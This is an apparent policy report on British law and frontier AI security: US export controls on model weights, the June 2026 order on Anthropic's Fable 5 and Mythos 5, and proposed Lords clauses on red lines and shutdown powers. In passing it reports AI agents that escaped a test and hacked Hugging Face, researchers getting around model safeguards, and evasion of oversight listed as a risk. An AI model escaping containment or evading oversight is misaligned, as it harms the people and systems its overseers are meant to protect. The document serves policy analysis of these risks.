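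Ministers could add frontier model weights to the export control list by secondary legislation. This would make it harder for a laboratory to escape a British security law by moving its files abroad, because it would need permission to move them. But standing licences already allow exports of many dual-use items to the United States, so ministers would also have to exclude weights from those licences. The control would have no effect on a model that Google had trained and stored entirely abroad.

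### American export controls

The US Commerce Department's export rules cover more than shipments across the border. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and passing it from one foreign country to another as a "reexport".

If the US Commerce Department required a licence for every transfer of a laboratory's model weights, the American parent company would need one to send them from California to London. If the London office then let an Indian engineer open the files, that could count as a reexport to India, even if the engineer never left the UK. American officials could therefore decide which researchers at a British company were allowed to work on its best model.

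The Biden administration tried to create a standing control of this kind with its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. The rule would have added the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the American export control list. It largely exempted companies based in the United States and close allies, including Britain, so London laboratories could probably have carried on much as before. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. No general control on weights appears to have replaced it by early December 2026, but the Commerce Department can still tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence.

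### The June 2026 order

Anthropic received such a letter three days after releasing two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners to use for cyber defence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
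| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for listed organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

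The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, also lost access to Mythos 5.

The British public lost access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks but could still use Anthropic's older models. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* objects that a decision made abroad took away a model British firms had started building on. Those firms had only had it for three days, so few can have depended on it. The same order would do much more harm if a hospital had been using the model for a year. British partners waited longer for Mythos 5, since the organisations approved on 26 June were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest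 U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the ban included its foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls also applied to any location outside the United States, so an American in Anthropic's London office may have been barred too. The letter of 26 June left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place but allowed foreign staff to use Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of the model. For four days, British employees could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

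AISI had tested both models before their release. The order applied to foreign governments, and there is no public sign of an exemption for AISI, so it presumably lost access on 12 June. It was testing Mythos 5 again in July. No such order was in force in September, when Anthropic left AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

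The British government had no legal power to stop any of this. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that it was "in touch with" the American government and declined to comment on American export decisions.

### Whether the order was lawful

The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreigner, including the British. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that answering a customer's question counts as an export. The customer receives text, not the weights, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not enough for an export. Commerce could reply that a customer can train a rival model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, since the rules do not treat ordinary software as released source code just because an expert could, with great effort,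 reconstruct the code.

A user of the models sued on 23 June. Even a victory on this point might do little for researchers in London, because the essay accepts that opening the weight files themselves is probably a release of technology. American controls therefore have their strongest legal basis when applied to the people a laboratory needs most.

Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to deal with security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity to it, according to DW, but it reserved the right to reimpose them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter with as little warning.

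### Access to evidence

Under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, an American technology provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over customer data it controls, even if the servers are in London. The Act also allows agreements with other countries, and the one with Britain came into force in October 2022. Before then, American law generally stopped providers from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign police, who had to ask the American authorities for help and often waited months.

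Under the UK-US Data Access Agreement, British investigators can now send an order for data directly to an American provider in a serious criminal case. If hackers stole a laboratory's weights and discussed the theft by Gmail, the police could send Google an order for the emails. But they cannot use the agreement to target Americans or anyone in the United States, and American investigators cannot use it to target people in Britain.

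The agreement is much less useful for obtaining a laboratory's own records. Google's logs of who opened its weight files are not a customer's data. Anthropic is a customer when it stores weights with Amazon, but it is an American company, so British investigators could not use the agreement to target it. They would have to use ordinary British powers against whoever held the records in Britain, or make a formal request to the US government.

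### Telling investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must decide this without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

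If hackers copied Gemini's weights from a research system in King's Cross, DeepMind would probably have no duty to tell a British regulator, but Alphabet might have to tell its shareholders. Alphabet could argue that the theft was too small to matter to a company its size, because its products still worked and it still had the files. That argument would be hard to defend if investors valued the company partly for its lead in AI. Any disclosure would go to the public rather than the NCSC, and it need not include technical details that would help other laboratories defend themselves.

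### When London and Washington disagree

Suppose an American laboratory sells its model directly to British hospitals, employs 200 people in London and stores the weights in Oregon. Suppose also that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has become law, with regulations that cover the company. The NCSC suspects that foreign hackers have got into the storage system. In the same week, the US Department of Commerce forbids the company to give any foreigner access to the weights, or to technical information about the model, without a licence.

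| Request from London | Binding in Britain? | Forbidden by Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI asks to test the next model | No | Yes |
| The Information Commission demands the storage system's access logs | Yes | Probably not |
| A minister orders the company to close a compromised account | Yes | No |
| A minister orders the company to let an NCSC specialist inspect the weight files | Yes | Yes |

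Only the inspection puts the company in serious difficulty. The company can refuse AISI without breaking British law, and it can probably hand over the logs, because a list of names, times and file sizes reveals almost nothing about how to build the model. It can also close the account without giving a foreigner anything.

Both orders bind the American parent, because it provides the service in Britain. The London subsidiary must obey British law, but American export rules also apply to any American technology it holds. A British engineer in London who gave the specialist access to the files could be committing a crime under American law, and might be arrested on a later visit to the United States.

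Disobeying the minister could cost the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Wilfully breaking American export controls can mean up to 20 years in prison, so most executives in California would obey the US government first.

The company would have several ways to avoid the choice. It could show the specialist the storage system's settings and a dummy file instead of the weights, or offer to have an American specialist do the inspection in Oregon. It could apply for an American licence and ask the minister to vary the direction in the meantime. It could also challenge the minister in the British courts. Challenging an American export control decision would be harder, because Congress has exempted most such decisions from the usual law on challenging government agencies. As a last resort, the company could stop selling the model in Britain, but that would leave the hospitals worse off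 than the inspection dispute did.

Britain could try to overrule Washington under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Ministers can use the Act to bar people doing business in Britain from complying with foreign trade controls that damage British trading interests. In 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, ministers used it to order several companies, including the engineering firm John Brown, to ignore the ban. John Brown shipped its turbines, and Washington imposed sanctions on it, then lifted them that November.

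John Brown's turbines were in Scotland, whereas the laboratory in this example has no copy of the weights in London. Its parent could close every London account from California within minutes. A British order to ignore the American ban would be much stronger if the weights, and enough chips to run them, were already in Britain. Even then, ministers would be asking the subsidiary's staff to risk prosecution in the United States.

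### Sharing information between governments

The NCSC would probably contact its American counterparts before a minister issued any order. Both governments want to stop hostile states from obtaining the model weights, and American officials could inspect the Oregon servers without breaching US export controls.

The current NIS Regulations limit what British regulators can send abroad. The only foreign recipients they mention are public authorities in the EU, so the Information Commission could not rely on them to send an incident report to the US government. Information must be relevant and proportionate to the purpose of sharing it, and regulators need not give EU authorities anything confidential or commercially damaging. The Bill as introduced would have allowed wider sharing, and the limits the government announced in October 2026 would still permit sharing with the United States.

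These limits apply to officials, not to the laboratory, so a London subsidiary can tell its American parent about a break-in at once, and the parent may then tell Washington. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to important new models and quick warnings about serious ways around their safeguards. Its 2025 agreement with Britain contains no equivalent of either promise, so American officials may often know more than British ones about a model in use in both countries.

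Chatham House reports that the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey in 2026 recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. A guarantee could require Washington to give notice before cutting off British hospitals' access, or to exempt AISI and the London staff of American laboratories. But Washington would be giving up some of its freedom to act quickly, and Britain has little to offer in return except AISI's expertise and its own intelligence on the people trying to steal the models.

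## The dispute over regulating developers directly

In the autumn of 2026, peers and MPs proposed several laws aimed at the companies that build frontier AI. The government resisted most of them, partly because ministers feared that American developers might respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. The main proposals dealt with what a model might do, and none was mainly meant to stop a foreign state from stealing one.

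### Safety, resilience and security

Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes that the UK government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition is broad enough to include almost anything that can go wrong with AI, and the debate often runs together three problems that need different solutions:

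| Problem | Example | Who can best prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model | A model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon | The developer |
| Resilience of services that use it | A hospital can't sort emergency calls because its model is down | The hospital and its suppliers |
| Security of the developer | A foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights | The developer and its cloud companies |

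A developer could build a model that refuses every dangerous request and never suffers an outage, but store its weights on a server with a weak password. Testing the model's answers would not reveal that security flaw, and neither would a hospital's plan for coping with an outage.

The three problems affect one another. A thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals, so a developer's poor security can undo its safety work. But a law written for one problem may do little about the others.

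### The "red lines" clause

Baroness Kidron wanted AISI to approve AI products before anyone could offer them in Britain. Her new clause, as it stood in Parliament's list of 21 August, applied to AI products that count as relevant digital services, a category that includes cloud computing. Her separate amendment to clause 7 would have expressly included AI products in that category.

Under the new clause, a provider would have had to show that its product was not capable of any of these things:

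- evading human oversight or shutdown;
- copying itself, improving itself or acquiring computing power to a dangerous extent;
- attacking critical infrastructure on its own, or greatly speeding up such attacks;
- helping hostile states or other groups develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- supporting terrorist attacks on infrastructure;
- deceiving or manipulating people on a large scale;
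- otherwise compromising the security of data or services.

The best argument for Kidron's clause is that AISI has no power to delay a launch, even when it finds a serious problem. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a member of the Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, including ways to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The clause would have let AISI keep the model off the British market until Anthropic fixed the problem.

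As drafted, though, the clause was almost impossible to comply with. Testers can show that a model is able to help with a cyber attack, but they can't prove that no user will ever find a way to make it do so. The models best at finding software flaws are useful to both attackers and defenders, so a strict reading of the clause could have kept every leading model out of Britain, including those that British companies use to protect themselves.

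The wording of one red line was also faulty. It covered "resisting" any action that compromises the security of data. Read literally, it would have prohibited an AI security tool that fought off a hacker. The drafters had probably borrowed the phrase from the NIS Regulations, which define security as the ability to resist such actions.

Kidron's explanation referred to "certain frontier AI products", but the clause itself had no threshold limiting it to them. It set no deadline for AISI's decision and provided no appeal. According to Narayan, AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. That is a large team for testing a few frontier models, but it is far too small to approve every AI product on the market. A later draft could have fixed most of these faults by covering only the most capable models and asking for evidence that the risk was low.

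Even a better draft would have done little to prevent the theft of model weights. A developer would have needed approval only when it offered the product in Britain, so it could have kept an unreleased model on a poorly secured server without AISI reviewing it. The clause also did not make approval depend on how well the developer protected the weights. A later list from UK Parliament includes a more promising proposal from Lord Clement-Jones to give AISI powers to set standards, inspect and enforce. Those powers could have helped prevent theft if the standards had covered the storage of weights as well as the behaviour of models.

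### The shutdown clause

Clement-Jones and Kidron also proposed "last-resort powers". Ministers could have made regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that many people in Britain or essential services use. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions were met:

1. There was a compromise of important computer systems.
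2. An AI system had caused it or contributed to it.
3. It carried a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life.

Much of the clause was about preparing for a shutdown. Operators would have had to install whatever equipment they needed to obey an order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements could have meant up to two years in prison. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

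The preparation might have been worth having even if no minister ever gave the order, because officials should already know how to contact the developer if an AI agent is moving through an electricity company's network.

The drawback of shutting down a data centre is that it may also cut off hundreds of customers that have nothing to do with the emergency. A hospital that depends on the model would lose it too. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a different criticism, that British firms also need to become less reliant on foreign technology.

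The shutdown power would not normally have applied to a theft of model weights, because the thief would usually be a human hacker rather than an AI system. It might have applied later, if the thief used the stolen model to attack Britain. Even then, the minister could have shut down only the developer's copies, while the thief's copy kept running in a data centre abroad. A shutdown power works only if everyone who holds a copy of the model obeys the order, so its supporters have good reason to want strict security at the laboratories as well.

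### The government's reasons for refusing

Speaking for the government, Baroness Lloyd opposed the new clauses. She argued that the Bill regulates critical organisations rather than technologies, that regulating developers would not stop hostile people misusing AI, and that ministers could tell operators to stop using a dangerous tool.

The focus on organisations has advantages. A hospital has to keep its systems secure whether it uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all, and Parliament need not amend the law whenever the technology changes. When the Lords debated the Bill in July, the government described its scope by listing kinds of organisation, according to Westminster Brief, including data centres, managed service providers and "large load controllers", which manage the flow of electricity to and from smart appliances.

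Lloyd's distinction is a good objection to Kidron's clause, which would have regulated products, but a weak objection to a duty to guard model weights, because a laboratory is an organisation too. Parliament could require Google DeepMind to control who copies its files without making any judgement about language models. Whether a laboratory is critical is a separate question.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who should be responsible. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) complained that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". Developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations often have less money and are less able to find the risks. The committee was thinking of harms such as discrimination,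 but its reasoning applies even more clearly to the theft of model weights, because a hospital can test a model for bias but cannot check who has access to the developer's weight files.

Lloyd's point about misuse is largely right as far as it goes. Criminals can download a model whose developer has published the weights, remove its refusals and run it on their own machines. A British duty on OpenAI would not affect them, or a hostile state that had trained a capable model itself.

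Theft is different because the thief needs the model's weights, which only the developer has. If the developer keeps them secure, a hostile state has to build an equivalent model or wait until somebody publishes one. A security duty might therefore delay hostile states by only a few months, but that could give British hospitals and banks time to fix the flaws that the model would find.

Ordering operators to stop using a tool is probably the government's most practical option. British companies have to obey such an order, and ministers can give one without an American developer's cooperation. It could even help after a model is stolen. If the thief was studying the stolen copy for ways to attack hospitals that used the same model, those hospitals would be safer once they had switched it off. But they would lose a useful service because of somebody else's poor security, and the thief would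 still have the model.

The government partly departed from Lloyd's position. Seven weeks after the Lords committee stage began, it tabled its own clause on AI agents, which singles out a technology even though its duties fall on regulated operators. Shortly before that, Narayan had told MPs that the government could not "rely solely" on developers to assess and manage the risks of AI. Narayan meant that the state needed its own expertise, some of which AISI provides. The statement is harder to reconcile with letting developers decide what access AISI has to new models.

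### The committee's ten gaps

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, has also pressed ministers to go further. On 4 September she wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

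The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

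The committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The committee praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a risk. It calls for a statutory regulator and compulsory incident reporting, and lists ten gaps in British law and policy. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how closing each gap would affect the theft of model weights, which was not the committee's main concern.

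| Gap | Would closing it help against theft? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Only if theft counts as a harm |
| No statutory power to get access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Yes, if the checks include security |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly |
| No required safety evidence before release | Very little, since a thief can strike earlier |
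| No compulsory incident reporting | Yes, if theft counts as an incident |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No, because the thief runs a separate copy |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Not directly |
| Weak liability and redress | Perhaps, if victims could sue a careless developer |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for an engineer who reports bad security |

Neither the report's summary nor its list of chapters mentions the theft of model weights or espionage against laboratories. The omission is surprising because the committee cites the MI5 chief's October speech, though for his remarks on how hostile people use AI.

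Two of the gaps, containment and irreversible release, come close to the subject. Containment means stopping a model from escaping the laboratory's systems during training or testing, and some of the same controls would also stop a thief. For example, a cap on traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights slows an escaping agent and a foreign hacker equally. Irreversible release mainly concerns developers who publish weights on purpose and cannot recall the files afterwards. A theft is just as irreversible, but rules about when a company may publish its weights would not apply to a company that never meant to publish them.

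The committee also sets out five approaches that it thinks may have to work together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm has the most potential to reduce the theft of model weights. If Parliament wrote it broadly enough, a developer that protected its weights poorly could be in breach if somebody stole them and used them to attack a hospital. But a court would decide the case only after the damage was done. Under a specific duty to secure the weights, the developer would know more clearly beforehand what it had to do.

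### Reynolds and Byrne

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on AI risks in a BBC interview on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so Britain has limited power over them (see also Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). If Britain made independent testing compulsory and companies stayed away, it would, in Reynolds's words, have "lost access to the frontier models", and the models would still exist.

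If regulation led developers to withhold their models, Britain would lose tools that its hospitals and cyber defenders could use, while hostile states went on using whatever they had. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also fear that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. AISI would then know less about the risks than it does now. The fear is reasonable, since American developers withheld models from AISI in September without any British law to object to, though the same episode shows how little protection the voluntary approach gives.

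Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament has that legal power, and foreign companies in other industries routinely accept such terms. A Japanese carmaker, for example, has to meet British safety standards for the cars it sells in Britain, wherever it builds them.

Reynolds could accept all of that and still disagree, because the dispute is about how companies would respond to regulation. A carmaker or an AI developer that leaves Britain loses its British sales, but the developer may be short of chips and able to sell the same computing time to customers elsewhere. Byrne's case is stronger if Britain asks for something the developer already does for another large market, such as the European Union, than if it demands a separate approval for each new model.

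Reynolds also argued that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *Guardrails for growth* partly agrees about the difficulty, acknowledging that most leading models come from firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. But a British court can fine Google DeepMind's British company, so the argument is stronger for the sale of foreign models than for the security of DeepMind's laboratory in King's Cross.

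### The evidence on delayed releases

The best available evidence on Reynolds's fear is the Centre for the Governance of AI's study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the source of the figures of 7% for Britain and 11% for the EU. The researchers examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

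They found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity or poor support for a language, and three had no attributed cause. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on using personal data for training. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than those that handled text.

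Regulation sometimes keeps models out, as Reynolds fears. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays, probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. A British minister could reasonably conclude that clear guidance matters as much as a rule's content.

Other findings are less helpful to Reynolds. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use the model from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, roughly double the overall rate, so the overall rate overstates the problem for at least some other companies. Delays also became rarer over time,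 and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europe than regulation.

The study's headline percentages combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived, and give minor releases the same weight as flagship models. Companies seldom explain delays fully, so the causes are partly guesswork. The study covers only four American companies, so it leaves out Chinese developers.

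Most importantly, the study contains no example of the kind of law Reynolds was rejecting. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose AI took effect only in August 2025 and could not be enforced until August 2026, after the data ended. A law like Kidron's would probably cause more delay than data protection rules have, because every product would have to wait for AISI's approval. The 7% figure therefore can't show how much access Britain would lose under such a law, and the study did not measure AISI's access to models before release.

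### Whether a security duty carries the same risk

A duty to protect model weights need not delay any launch. If the duty applied to a company because staff in Britain could access them, the company would have to restrict copying and keep proper logs whether or not it was about to release a model. It could not avoid the duty by withholding the product from British customers, so the duty would give it no reason to do so. This is an advantage of regulating the developer as an organisation, as a telecoms-style law would do.

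Direct regulation might instead lead a developer to cut its London staff off from the weights or become warier of AISI. These are real drawbacks, but they differ from the one Reynolds described, and the figures on delayed releases provide almost no evidence about them.

Ministers prefer an international agreement. Andy Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on how to use the presidency to secure a convention on AI safety and security.

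At the same hearing, Burnham read out a letter from AISI warning that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence of faster progress as a result (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If so, a stolen model is valuable for more than its answers, because the thief can use it to help build a successor. An agreement on human control would not prevent such theft, because a government could keep its own models under strict human supervision and still send spies to steal Google DeepMind's. A convention would therefore need separate terms on theft, though states have rarely kept promises not to spy on one another.
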